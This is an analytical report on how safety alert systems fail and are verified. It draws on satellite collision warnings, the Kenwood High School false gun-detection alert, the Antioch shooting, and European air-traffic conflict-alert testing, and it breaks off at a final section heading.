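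A threshold of 3 in 10 million removes most of the problem with diluted probabilities. For a combined radius of 20 metres, the uncertainty at which even a predicted direct hit falls below the threshold rises from 1.4 km to about 26 km. At σ = 1,000 metres, the chance of failing to warn of a direct hit drops from 50% to 0.15%. That chance stays small over the range of uncertainties that operators normally encounter, but it still varies with the quality of the data, which is why Balch and colleagues considered low thresholds an unproductive remedy.

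The drawback is a very large number of unnecessary manoeuvres. If each had removed a risk of 3 in 10 million, the 207,152 manoeuvres would have prevented 0.06 collisions, a rate of about one every eight years. The real benefit is probably larger, because many of the risks must have been well above the threshold. However, Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up probabilities in this way may not give the long-term frequency of collisions, because the standard calculation rests on a hidden assumption.

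Frequent warnings do not desensitise software, but manoeuvres made in response to false alerts use propellant and change the satellite's path, as Iridium 33's burns did. Other operators therefore need to know about every manoeuvre.

The number of manoeuvres is a poor measure of how dangerous orbit has become. Starlink satellites made 144,404 in the six months to May 2025, but de Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives 148,696 for the following half-year, before the count rose to 207,152. The ten objects that prompted the most manoeuvres in the latest period were all satellites rather than debris, and together accounted for about 7% of the total.

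Advance agreements have replaced some of the emails. When another operator's satellite crosses the Starlink orbits, that operator is usually responsible for avoiding a collision early on, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. If the first operator fails to act, a Starlink satellite can still move. This would have helped with Aeolus, because it doesn't require anyone to answer a message at the last minute.

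Avoiding collisions requires good data from both operators. SpaceX complains that some operators publish no predicted paths, and that others publish physically impossible ones or understate their uncertainty. As the Iridium replay shows, understated uncertainty can make the computed probability of a collision practically zero, so that even a very sensitive rule misses a collision course. SpaceX has a commercial interest in stricter reporting by its competitors, but Shepperd's analysis supports its point. Eutelsat's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), which several operators wrote together, acknowledges that some of its recommendations are aspirational because the infrastructure for sharing data is still being developed.

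There is also a gap in screening newly launched satellites. According to SpaceX, the military can take from one day to several weeks after launch screening ends to catalogue them, and until then it cannot check them for close approaches. SpaceX releases its own satellites at an altitude of about 300 km, where there is little other traffic, and uploads their predicted paths within hours.

### The US civil warning service

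The US Department of Commerce is developing a civilian service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), to take over collision warnings from the military. The Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* reports that 87 organisations with more than 11,380 satellites were pilot users in October 2026, up from 17 organisations in February. One of them is SpaceX, whose manoeuvre rates imply a fleet of roughly 9,800, so most of the satellites in the pilot are probably Starlinks.

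The transfer has no public completion date. The department was still working in May 2026 to remove known risks from the system before publishing a new timeline, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions*. The office provides the data "as is", with no warranty that they are free of errors.

Twelve national governments also have accounts, but China and Russia do not. SpaceX reports that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their predicted paths nor their contact details, although they control a significant portion of the satellites that can manoeuvre. Iridium's satellites now have a few close approaches with others whose operators do not cooperate, and Shepperd warns that the next unexpected collision could come from one of these.

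## Gun detection in schools, where a withdrawn alert still led to a police response

In October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Safety officials recognised the mistake within two minutes, but the message cancelling the alert went unread. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed the student and three of his friends.

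### How the software looks for guns

Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert, runs on a school's existing security cameras. A learned image detector searches the video for objects that look like firearms and scores each one. If a score passes a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image. If they approve it, school officials get an alert that can include video and an enlarged picture of the object (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026).

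A conflict alert is based on a track, but an image detector can give a high score to a single frame without any information about where the object came from. Omnilert advertises a three-step process that recognises both a gun and behaviour consistent with gun violence, so its software probably uses some information about movement too.

But combining video frames helps less than combining radar sweeps, whose errors are largely independent. Suppose a detector mistakes a harmless object for a gun in one frame out of 1,000. If the errors were independent, requiring three such frames in a row would cut the rate to one in a billion. But when a student holds a shiny object at an awkward angle for two seconds, every frame looks much the same, so a detector that is wrong about the first frame will probably be wrong about the next two.

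A tracker keeps updating, so a conflict alert stops once the rule for a conflict is no longer met, whereas a gun alert is a message about one moment. The student may put the object in his pocket a second later, but the picture stays on people's phones, and they will go on believing it unless they read a second message that withdraws the alert.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home after football practice. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police. The dispatch time and the account of what Omnilert's staff did come from the students' lawsuit, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

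| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert's staff approve the image and the alert goes out |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

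Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a November 2025 report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. Only the school system's safety department was supposed to judge the alert and call the police. Principals and other staff received it, in the words of the joint statement, "for awareness purposes". According to the lawsuit, an automatic cancellation notice went to everyone who had received the alert.

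The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*. She could have done so only if she knew about it, and the inspector general concluded that she had not seen it, although that conclusion seems to rest largely on her own account.

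The warning became more alarming as people passed it on. The principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica. According to the lawsuit, she sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The lawsuit alleges that the officers had the screenshot but did not review it before drawing their guns.

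One of the police department's sergeants had helped cancel the alert, so the department already had the information that would have stopped the response. But the cancellation only stopped the alert from reaching the police through the safety department, which was the official route. The principal's message reached them through the resource officer and the precinct, a route that Omnilert's software did not control. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

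At least six police cars came, and officers ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. According to the lawsuit, as quoted in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, an officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

### Whether the system worked as intended

Omnilert said in October 2025 that the system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. The school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, agreed that the program "did what it was supposed to do" (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*). The police said their officers had acted proportionately on the information they had (Underhill, *Teen Handcuffed After AI Mistakes Doritos for Gun*, 2025).

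This is a fair description of the detector but a much less convincing one of the whole system. Omnilert sets the detector to forward anything that could be a firearm, because it considers a missed gun the worst outcome. The inspector general found that the notification design could cause people to miss a cancellation, and that weak school procedures let cancelled alerts reach the police as active threats. After the students sued in November 2026, Omnilert apologised to them and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district still stood by the technology, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

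The district had a review procedure, and its reviewers quickly reached the right answer, but it lacked an effective rule for people outside the review who also had the picture. The lawsuit therefore goes too far in alleging that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026). Training was also patchy. Officials told the inspector general that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could produce no attendance records. UA.News reports that, according to the inspector general, Kenwood's principal had received no such training.

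Allen's family suspects racial bias. Allen and his three friends are Black, and his grandfather doubts that the software would have flagged a white person or that the principal would have called the police about one. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and not a person's race or gender. But a detector that takes no account of race could still make more errors for some skin tones, for instance if a dark object stands out less against a dark hand in the evening. Comparing false alert rates between groups would be a better test, though no test of the software could show whether the principal would have called the police about a white person.

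### Can human review make a false detection harmless?

The rival firm VOLT AI also relies on human review. In WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026), its head, Dmitry Sokolowski, says that its system would never make an error like Kenwood's because people verify every detection. They can replay a few seconds before and after the image, which he says ensures that no false positives reach schools or the emergency services.

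Omnilert's staff approved the Kenwood alert and the safety officials then rejected it, so human reviewers can disagree about the same object. The rejection was correct, but it did not protect the students from the police response. Giving reviewers more context, as VOLT AI does, should reduce review errors, but a person who sees a blurred object in a student's hand still has to guess.

Review makes a false detection harmless only if the reviewers are right and nobody else acts on the alert. Each additional recipient makes the second condition harder to meet. Engel says the system produces 12 false positives a day in Baltimore County, which would be about 8,800 in two years. If 12 people besides the three reviewers receive each one, there would be about 105,000 chances for someone to miss a cancellation and call the police. An error rate of one in 100,000 would be enough to produce about one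 incident like Kenwood's in that time.

The district could instead send the alert only to the reviewers and notify the others once someone has validated it. At Kenwood this would have delayed their notification by a minute or two. With a real gunman that delay could be serious, since a principal who knew at once could start moving students away. As a compromise, the district could alert the principal immediately but mark the alert as unreviewed, and replace the picture with the word "cancelled" as soon as the reviewers reject it. A screenshot taken before then would still show the picture, so the police would still need to check with the safety department before treating a forwarded picture as a threat.

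False detections can also disrupt a school without any police action. The AI Incident Database lists a reported false Omnilert alert at Parkville High, in the same district, that led staff to relocate students. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* says a school went into lockdown after a detector from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a clarinet as a gun.

### What the 99% figure measures

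The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County were false positives, and The New Republic attributes a similar figure to the inspector general. His findings, as Matthews describes them, were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would have reached the district, and fewer than four would have reached the police.

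Some of the alerts that didn't require the police were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were false. Still, a high score means little by itself. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at Kenwood at 90%. If that score were typical of the alerts that reach the district, and the scores were accurate probabilities, about nine in ten of those alerts would involve guns. The actual share is far lower because guns are rare in schools.

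The inspector general's percentages cannot show how often the software misses guns, because a missed gun produces no alert to count. Councilman Julian Jones said the school system and police had shown him examples in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement that quotes him gives no number and describes none of the cases.

Baltimore City, a separate school district, uses a different technology, walk-through scanners made by Evolv. About 30% of the 14,000 daily entries at 27 high schools trigger an alert, nearly always for things like laptops and drink containers, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in part of the next. School officials suggested that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, but the count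 would also be low if the scanners missed weapons. The US Federal Trade Commission had alleged that Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons in several schools, and the company settled.

### The gun that the cameras did not detect at Antioch

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and wounded another before shooting himself. The district had bought Omnilert's gun detection system in 2023 for $1 million. The system was running at Antioch but gave no alert before the shooting.

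A district spokesman said the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun was not visible and this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system". A sharper or closer camera may be enough to detect a distant gun, but a hidden gun requires a camera at another angle.

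Distance matters because a far-off gun covers very few pixels. If a camera has a 90-degree view and its picture is 1,920 pixels wide, the picture spans 10 metres at a distance of 5 metres, and a 20-centimetre pistol seen from the side is about 38 pixels long. At 20 metres the pistol is about 10 pixels long, and a phone held in the same way may look almost identical.

A wounded student sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system in May 2026. He alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. Omnilert blames the district's choice of which cameras to connect, according to WPLN, and points out that the same camera later alerted on police officers who had drawn their guns. The later alert is good evidence that the software was working, which means that a working system can miss a school shooting.

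A detection rate measured only on guns in clear view therefore says little about how well a school is protected. Suppose the software flags 95% of guns that a connected camera can see clearly, but only 40% of gunmen show their weapon to such a camera before they fire. The chance of a warning is then

0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

A perfect detector would raise this only to 0.40, while better camera coverage that increased the 40% to 60% would raise it to 0.57. The 40% would vary by school, depending on the number of cameras, their positions and where people gather.

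The benefit also depends on how early the gun is visible. If a gunman keeps a pistol in his bag until he starts shooting, the cameras can detect it at most a few seconds beforehand, which is less time than the review at Kenwood took. The system has a better chance against someone who carries a rifle openly across a car park. In an earlier press release, Omnilert said that most attackers were outside and visible on camera, and named Sandy Hook and Uvalde, but two cases are too few to show how common this is. David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, told Ars Technica that he had never seen one "where there was a lack of notification". His point applies once the shooting has started, but the case for a gun detector rests on warning people before the first shot.

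Omnilert (2026) now says its product is designed to identify "visible firearms", which is more accurate than its earlier claim that it detected guns "in a vast array of environments". Nashville has since connected more cameras and added another gun detection system in middle and high schools.

### Changes since Kenwood

Baltimore County's first response was mostly training. In October 2025 the district promised reminders about Omnilert in its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns directly to senior officials. The police said they would remind resource officers of the after-hours procedure. In November the inspector general recommended training executive staff and police twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt these recommendations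 and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that month.

Fewer recipients and a single app should help more than reminders. The principal at Kenwood had enough concern and time to study the video for a possible gun 13 minutes after the alert, and she only needed to see that colleagues had already cancelled the alert.

The four students want a court to decide whether the changes are sufficient. They seek damages and an order barring the district and the police from using Omnilert until adequate training and verification procedures are in place. The district's contract with the company ends in 2027.

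## How such a system can be verified

Verifying a whole system means checking the tracker, the alert rule and the human response, and how they affect one another. At Kenwood High School, reviewers caught a mistake by Omnilert's gun detector, but the police came anyway. Testing the detector alone could not have revealed that failure. Europe's Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA) is a good example of whole-system verification because much of the guidance on specifying, tuning and testing it is public.

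### Checking the software against its specification

The 17 numbered requirements in EUROCONTROL's guidelines contain no performance figures, so each control centre has to set its own. For instance, a centre must keep nuisance alerts to "an effective minimum", which depends on human factors and local circumstances. In the second part of the guidelines, EUROCONTROL (2017) advises centres to write testable requirements, for example by replacing "immediately" with "within 3 seconds of the event 99% of the time".

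Engineers then check whether the software does what its specification describes. In the most thorough method, one group builds the operational system while other engineers write a separate model of it from the same specification. Both programs process the same invented scenarios and then the same recorded traffic, which contains situations the test designers may have overlooked. The engineers compare the programs' alerts and intermediate values. Any difference points to an error in one program or an ambiguity in the specification.

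Two programs written to the same specification can agree even when the specification is wrong. If it excludes aircraft that report no altitude, both programs will miss conflicts involving those aircraft.

### Scoring the alert on recorded encounters

To find out whether the alerts are useful, engineers collect pairs of aircraft that came fairly close to each other in recorded traffic. They sort these encounters into five categories, partly by judgement and sometimes with controllers' advice. A fast copy of the alert software then processes the encounters again and again with different settings. EUROCONTROL lists possible targets:

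| Category of encounter | Required share alerted | Preferred share alerted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert necessary: the aircraft lost separation, or a late manoeuvre prevented it | at least 95% | 100% |
| 2. Alert desirable: no loss, but a warning would have been useful | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| 3. Alert unnecessary, but understandable to the controller | no limit | at most 30% |
| 4. Alert undesirable: little threat, and a warning would distract | no limit | at most 1% |
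| 5. Void, for example because the track data were wrong | no limit | no limit |

In addition, at most 75% of the alerted encounters, and preferably at most 50%, should come from categories 3 to 5. An estimated 81% to 87% of US conflict alerts are nuisance alerts, so they would probably miss this target, although the FAA researchers used different categories.

The targets for warning time are loose. Among category 1 and 2 encounters in which adequate warning was possible, up to 45% may get less than adequate warning. The average warning must reach 90% of the adequate time, but a system can meet that target even if an encounter gets no warning at all. For example, if 60 seconds is adequate, nine encounters with 60 seconds of warning and one with none average 54 seconds, which is exactly 90%.

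Whether a rule meets the limit on unwanted alerts depends on which encounters the engineers collect to test it. Dangerous encounters are rare, so engineers may have to search old recordings for them. Suppose a test file contains 100 encounters that need an alert and 1,000 that do not, and the rule alerts for 95 of the 100 and 200 of the 1,000. About 68% of its alerts are unwanted, so it passes. If live traffic contains only 10 encounters that need an alert for every 1,000 that do not, about 95% of the same rule's alerts will be unwanted. A centre therefore has to measure this share in ordinary traffic, and use the collected encounters only to estimate how often the rule misses a danger. That estimate is also rough when the sample is small. For a rule that alerts for 95 of 100 encounters that need it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

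### Tuning the alert at a Belgian military centre

Belgium's military control centre at Semmerzake had an alert that its controllers frequently switched off. Fighter pilots fly in formation and turn sharply, and the rule predicted five minutes ahead, although surveillance data can generally support predictions of two minutes at most. In a case study, EUROCONTROL (2009) ran 71 minutes of recorded tracks through a model of the system and got 339 alerts. Of these, 35 were for aircraft flying in formation, and 33 came from split tracks, where the tracker had created a second track for a single aircraft.

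EUROCONTROL advises against suppressing split-track alerts by requiring the system to detect a conflict more times before it alerts, because this makes the whole alert perform worse. Engineers at Semmerzake instead wrote logic to recognise a split track, which typically appears right next to an existing track and has the same transponder code or none. Other logic recognised formations from the aircraft's distance apart, heading, speed and height. Together they reduced split-track alerts from 33 to 1 and formation alerts from 35 to none, without removing any of the 267 alerts between other aircraft.

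The engineers then shortened the look-ahead time, used different settings for different areas, and assumed that certain slow aircraft without a reported altitude were flying low. The final version gave 25 alerts. They judged seven of these to be wanted, so 72% were unwanted, just within the 75% limit.

These results are good evidence that the changes remove nuisance alerts, but weak evidence that they keep the wanted ones. The engineers designed and tested the changes on the same 71 minutes of recordings. The last round of tuning removed none of the seven wanted alerts, but with so few cases the true loss rate could be as high as 35%. The new logic could also mistake two real aircraft for a split track and suppress a genuine conflict alert. The study recommends testing on more recordings and adding logic to detect when a split or a formation has ended.

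A more basic problem is that recorded tracks contain only what the tracker detected. In one recording, two F-16s started in formation and then separated, but the tracker produced a single track for both for 65 seconds. No rule can find a conflict between two aircraft that share a track. The pair is also missing from the test file, so the test does not count the missing alert as a miss. Such a test would also have overlooked the merged tracks at LaGuardia. To find these failures, testers need positions from a source independent of the tracker, such as satellite navigation recorders on the aircraft.

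### How often may each part fail?

SESAR, a European research programme for air traffic management, tried to extend the requirements to the whole chain, including the controller. Its *Consolidated baseline framework for Safety & Performance evaluation of STCA* (2011) names four hazards: the controller gets no alert, the system does not reliably draw attention to conflicts, the controller does not react effectively, or there are too many nuisance and false alerts. The framework provides for a maximum probability for each hazard but leaves every value "to be determined", because it depends on the local airspace. The requirement that deals most directly with the controller's reaction is adequate training, which has no numerical target.

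An earlier study, PASS, calculated example values for a model airspace in two steps (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010, *PASS Final report*). First, an event tree traces each hazard forward to its possible consequences, which gives the highest acceptable frequency of the hazard. A fault tree then works backward from the hazard and divides that frequency among its possible causes.

One result was that the alert may be out of service at most 0.00021 times per flight hour. For a centre that handles 500,000 flight hours a year, this allows

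0.00021 × 500,000 = 105 outages a year, or almost nine a month.

European specialists who reviewed the study objected that controllers would immediately lose trust in such an alert, making it useless. The objection points to a general weakness of fault trees, which normally use a fixed probability of human error. Here, one failure changes how people respond to the next alert, even when the system is working again.

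Another requirement limits an "erroneous design" of the alert algorithm to 0.000097 per flight hour. But a design error causes a failure whenever traffic produces the situation that the designers got wrong, not at random. That situation may arise daily at one centre and never at another.

PASS also simulated the chain, using models of surveillance, the conflict alert, TCAS (the onboard collision avoidance system), controllers and pilots. Its model of encounters was based on radar data covering about 3.4 million flight hours in five countries. The simulations showed that no setting of the conflict alert entirely prevents it from overlapping with TCAS, which a test of either system alone would not have revealed.

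The simulated controllers behaved like those in the PASS sample of real incidents, where about 70% gave an avoiding instruction within 10 seconds of the alert. In the FAA's recordings of routine alerts, the median delay was well over a minute. The PASS sample was biased towards serious incidents, so its faster responses are plausible for emergencies but would be a poor model of an ordinary shift.

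PASS did not model collisions because its data contained none. Even if all 3.4 million flight hours passed without a collision, that would show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about one in 1.1 million hours. The simulations therefore measured loss of separation and warning time, and someone still has to estimate how often a loss of separation leads to a collision.

The number of missed alerts depends on which alerting strategy a centre chooses. Under a "liberal" strategy, the rule is meant to alert only when less than half the required separation would remain, while under a "conservative" one it is meant to alert for any loss of separation. If two aircraft would pass with 70% of the required separation and the system doesn't alert, that counts as a miss only under the conservative strategy. Aveneau and colleagues therefore recommend that each centre choose a strategy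 before it sets targets.

### Should the safety case count on the alert?

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In European air traffic control, a safety case may not rely on the conflict alert to show that controllers keep aircraft far enough apart. EUROCONTROL's policy is also to ignore the alert when calculating how many aircraft a controller can handle.

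Suppose controllers at a centre fail to resolve 10 serious conflicts a year, and the alert catches eight of them. If the centre counted on the alert when deciding how much traffic to accept, it could accept more until controllers missed 50 conflicts a year. The alert would catch 40 of these, leaving 10 unresolved, as many as before the centre had an alert. But whenever the alert failed, conflicts would go unresolved at five times the earlier rate.

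The alert still needs its own safety case, because it can do harm. In one incident that PASS examined, a pilot received a controller's instruction to climb or descend just before a TCAS advisory to do the opposite. He followed the advisory. The study proposed that controllers' instructions should coincide and conflict with a TCAS advisory no more than four times a year at a centre with 500,000 flights.

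Controllers may still rely on an alert when the safety case assumes no benefit from it, so a centre should also measure whether they look for conflicts less carefully when the alert is on. Leaving the alert's benefit out of the safety case makes sense only where people can do the job without the alert. Satellite operators cannot look out for debris themselves, so any safety case for satellites has to include the benefit of the warnings.

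### Why tracking scores do not settle safety

Developers of trackers usually report scores from benchmarks such as MOTChallenge. A common detection-based score is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (missed positions + false positions + identity switches) / true positions

IDF1 is an identity-based score. It pairs each real object with at most one track for the entire recording and counts the positions at which the two agree:

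IDF1 = 2 × agreeing positions / (true positions + reported positions)

Suppose a radar updates every five seconds and two aircraft converge for 100 updates, which gives 200 true positions. Three imperfect trackers would score as follows:

| Tracker error | MOTA | IDF1 | Effect on the conflict alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels change places halfway | 0.99 | 0.50 | Sounds in time, but with the labels reversed |
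| Each track misses 10 scattered updates | 0.90 | 0.95 | Little or none |
| Each track misses the last 10 updates before the aircraft meet | 0.90 | 0.95 | May never sound |

The label swap is dangerous but hardly affects MOTA. IDF1 reveals the swap, but neither score distinguishes the harmless gaps from the dangerous ones. Both scores also average over all objects, and most aircraft are never close to a collision.

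How the gaps are distributed matters too. Suppose an alert rule needs five consecutive updates, and the tracker drops 5% of all updates. If the dropouts are independent, the chance that any given five updates are all there is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If a tracker instead loses 5% of encounters completely and has no gaps in the others, the five updates are available in 95% of encounters. Both trackers have a MOTA of 0.95 if they make no other errors.

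The tracker with independent dropouts may still be safer, because a dropout only restarts the count of consecutive updates. Over a minute, or 12 updates, this tracker fails to deliver five in a row in 1.7% of encounters. The other tracker leaves 5% of encounters without an alert, no matter how long the wait. A test therefore has to record the share of updates dropped, the longest gap in each dangerous encounter, and the warning time that remains.

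### Common-cause failure

Designers often treat the controller and the alert as two independent safeguards. If each fails to notice a conflict in one case out of 10, independence would mean that both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases. Now suppose that a fifth of each one's failures have a shared cause. The shared cause alone makes both fail in 0.02 of cases, and each has a further failure rate of 0.08 from separate causes:

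0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.026

The two safeguards now fail together more than two and a half times as often, although neither has become less reliable on its own. Halving the separate failures of both would reduce the probability that both fail only to about 0.022, whereas halving their shared failures would reduce it to about 0.016.

The most obvious shared cause of failure is the track, because the controller's display and the alert rule both depend on it. EUROCONTROL describes the alert as "independent alerting logic", and the logic is independent, but it uses the same track data as the display.

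Controllers' entries can be another shared cause. Some systems use the altitude to which the controller has cleared an aircraft, because this prevents alerts for aircraft that are about to level off. But if the controller enters the wrong altitude, the error may carry over to the rule. And if a pilot climbs through the cleared altitude, a rule based on that altitude will trigger an alert only once the aircraft has climbed too far. EUROCONTROL suggests using the altitude selected in the cockpit, which many aircraft transmit, or comparing it with the controller's entry. Either method gives the rule information that did not come from the controller.

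An analyst can estimate the fraction of failures that share a cause by reviewing past incidents and counting how often the controller and the alert failed for the same reason. Multiplying their separately measured failure rates to estimate how often both fail assumes that this fraction is zero.

### What formal proofs establish

Testing can cover only some of the possible situations. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds in every situation a model allows. Jeannin and colleagues (2017) applied it to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They identified the positions and speeds from which an advisory to climb or descend keeps two aircraft out of a near-collision, and confirmed the result with a computer-checked proof. They then found that some advisories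 in a development version of ACAS X conflicted with their theorem.

The proof assumes that the pilot begins to respond within a set delay and then accelerates at no less than a set rate. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 20 seconds from meeting, and one gets an advisory to climb at 25 feet per second. If its pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, that aircraft will be about 336 feet above the other when they meet. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to respond, it will be only about 86 feet above, less than the 100 feet that defines a near-collision. A proof for delays of up to 5 seconds is still correct, but it does not apply to this pilot. SESAR reports that pilots failed to follow 10% to 20% of TCAS advisories in the incidents that PASS studied. A proof about advisories also does not apply where the system gives none, as happened below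 900 feet in Washington.

Other researchers include human behaviour in the model. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) review this work in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. An analyst describes the steps of the operator's task, and a program called a model checker searches all combinations of human actions and machine states for one that leads to an accident. Some models also let the operator skip or repeat a limited number of steps.

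Searching a model of the Kenwood alert in which any recipient may overlook one message would quickly show how a cancelled alert can still reach the police. The analyst would not need to know how likely anyone is to overlook a message. If the search finds no accident, it proves only that the actions and errors listed in the model cannot cause one. The model would include the principal calling the police only if its author had thought of that possibility.

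Learned image recognition is harder to analyse, because nobody can write down every image that a camera might record. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) studies a neural network that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The researchers replaced the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position, based on measured error rates. A model checker could then calculate how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals, because they had measured the error rates on a limited number of images.

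This method proves a bound on the probability of an accident, provided the test images are representative and each error depends only on the aircraft's current position. The second condition is often doubtful. If glare causes the network to make an error in one image, it will probably cause another in the next, and such runs of errors can be much more dangerous than the same number of isolated ones. To apply the method to an alert system, analysts would also need a table of human responses, which are much harder to measure.

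### Tests with people, runtime checks and uncertainty displays

Testing the whole chain with real operators can reveal behaviour that designers did not model, such as controllers silencing an alert before dealing with the conflict. The test has to measure what people do as well as what they think of the system, because the two can differ, as they did in the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues.

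Simulator tests with unexpected conflicts cannot establish very low failure rates. Participants soon expect conflicts, so each can provide only a few surprises. In Kearney and colleagues' study, 26 controllers each faced one unexpected conflict. If all 26 had resolved it in time, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 11%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a centre would need about 300 surprises without a failure.

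Runtime checks examine the tracks while the system is in use. One standard check compares each new reading with the Kalman filter's prediction. For aircraft B in the first section, the prediction had a standard error of 40 metres and the radar 80 metres, so the squared difference should average 40² + 80² = 8,000. A difference of 100 metres gives

100² / 8,000 = 1.25

which is unremarkable, because the average is 1. A difference of 300 metres gives 11.25, which would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 readings. Either the reading is wrong or B has turned, and in both cases the predicted path is unreliable.

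Designers must still decide what the system should do with doubtful tracks. If it ignores them, it avoids false alerts but may miss a real danger, as happened at LaGuardia. EUROCONTROL requires a notice on controllers' screens when the conflict alert is unavailable. A similar notice for a group of poorly tracked vehicles would at least remind the controller that the absence of an alert does not mean there is no danger. Some errors also pass the check. For example, a single track that represents two aircraft in formation can agree well with every reading.

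Displaying the tracker's uncertainty leaves the decision to the person. The display could use a larger symbol for a poorly known position, or mark a track that has had no recent readings. McFadden and colleagues' tracking experiment gives some support for such displays. Participants noticed lost vessels more easily than identity switches, and the display marked only the lost vessels. But a display can show only the uncertainty that the tracker has estimated, and after an identity switch the tracker may assign high confidence to the wrong identity.

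Extra information also takes time to read. EUROCONTROL warns that too much of it may not help. It considers the time to the conflict a more reliable sign of urgency than the predicted miss distance. In the 26 seconds before the Washington collision, the severity-based alert that the NTSB recommended in 2026 would probably have been more useful to the controller than a display of the tracker's uncertainty.

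For a system like ASDE-X, a runtime check with a visible notice looks like the best first step, because it addresses a known failure and takes little of the controller's time. Only tests with people can show whether controllers see the notice and how they respond.

### Is any model of the operator valid?

All these calculations depend on a model of a human being, and any model simple enough to calculate with may be wrong. The accidents give this objection some support. A plausible model of the Washington tower might have assumed that the controller would either respond to the alert or miss it. He responded within about six seconds, but with a question that did not resolve the conflict. People also adapt, so a response rate measured with one alert rule may not hold after engineers change the rule.

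The objection is convincing against claims to have calculated a system's exact probability of failure, but much weaker against using a model to reject a design. Uber's test car in Tempe gave its operator 0.2 seconds of warning. Even the most alert driver could not have stopped the car in that time, so one can know the warning was too short without an accurate theory of attention.

Analysts can also turn the question round and calculate how well people would have to perform. In the first section's example, the tracker worked in 98% of dangerous encounters and the rule alerted in time in 95% of those. If the whole chain has to resolve at least 80% of dangerous encounters, people must resolve at least

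0.80 / (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.86

of the conflicts for which they get a timely alert. A centre can test this without modelling how controllers think. If 20 controllers each face one unexpected conflict in a realistic simulator and all of them resolve it, the centre can be 95% confident that the rate is above 86%, at least under those conditions. A target of 99.9% would need about 3,000 such trials, so for very demanding targets the objection largely stands.

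Controllers in a simulator know they are being watched and have not heard the same alarm all week, so the centre has to keep checking the result in operation. EUROCONTROL recommends analysing every significant safety event, whether or not the alert sounded, and tracking the number of alerts each month. It also warns that the alert's performance is likely to decline gradually if nobody updates its settings when routes and airspace change. These updates may be necessary several times a year.

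## Who is held responsible

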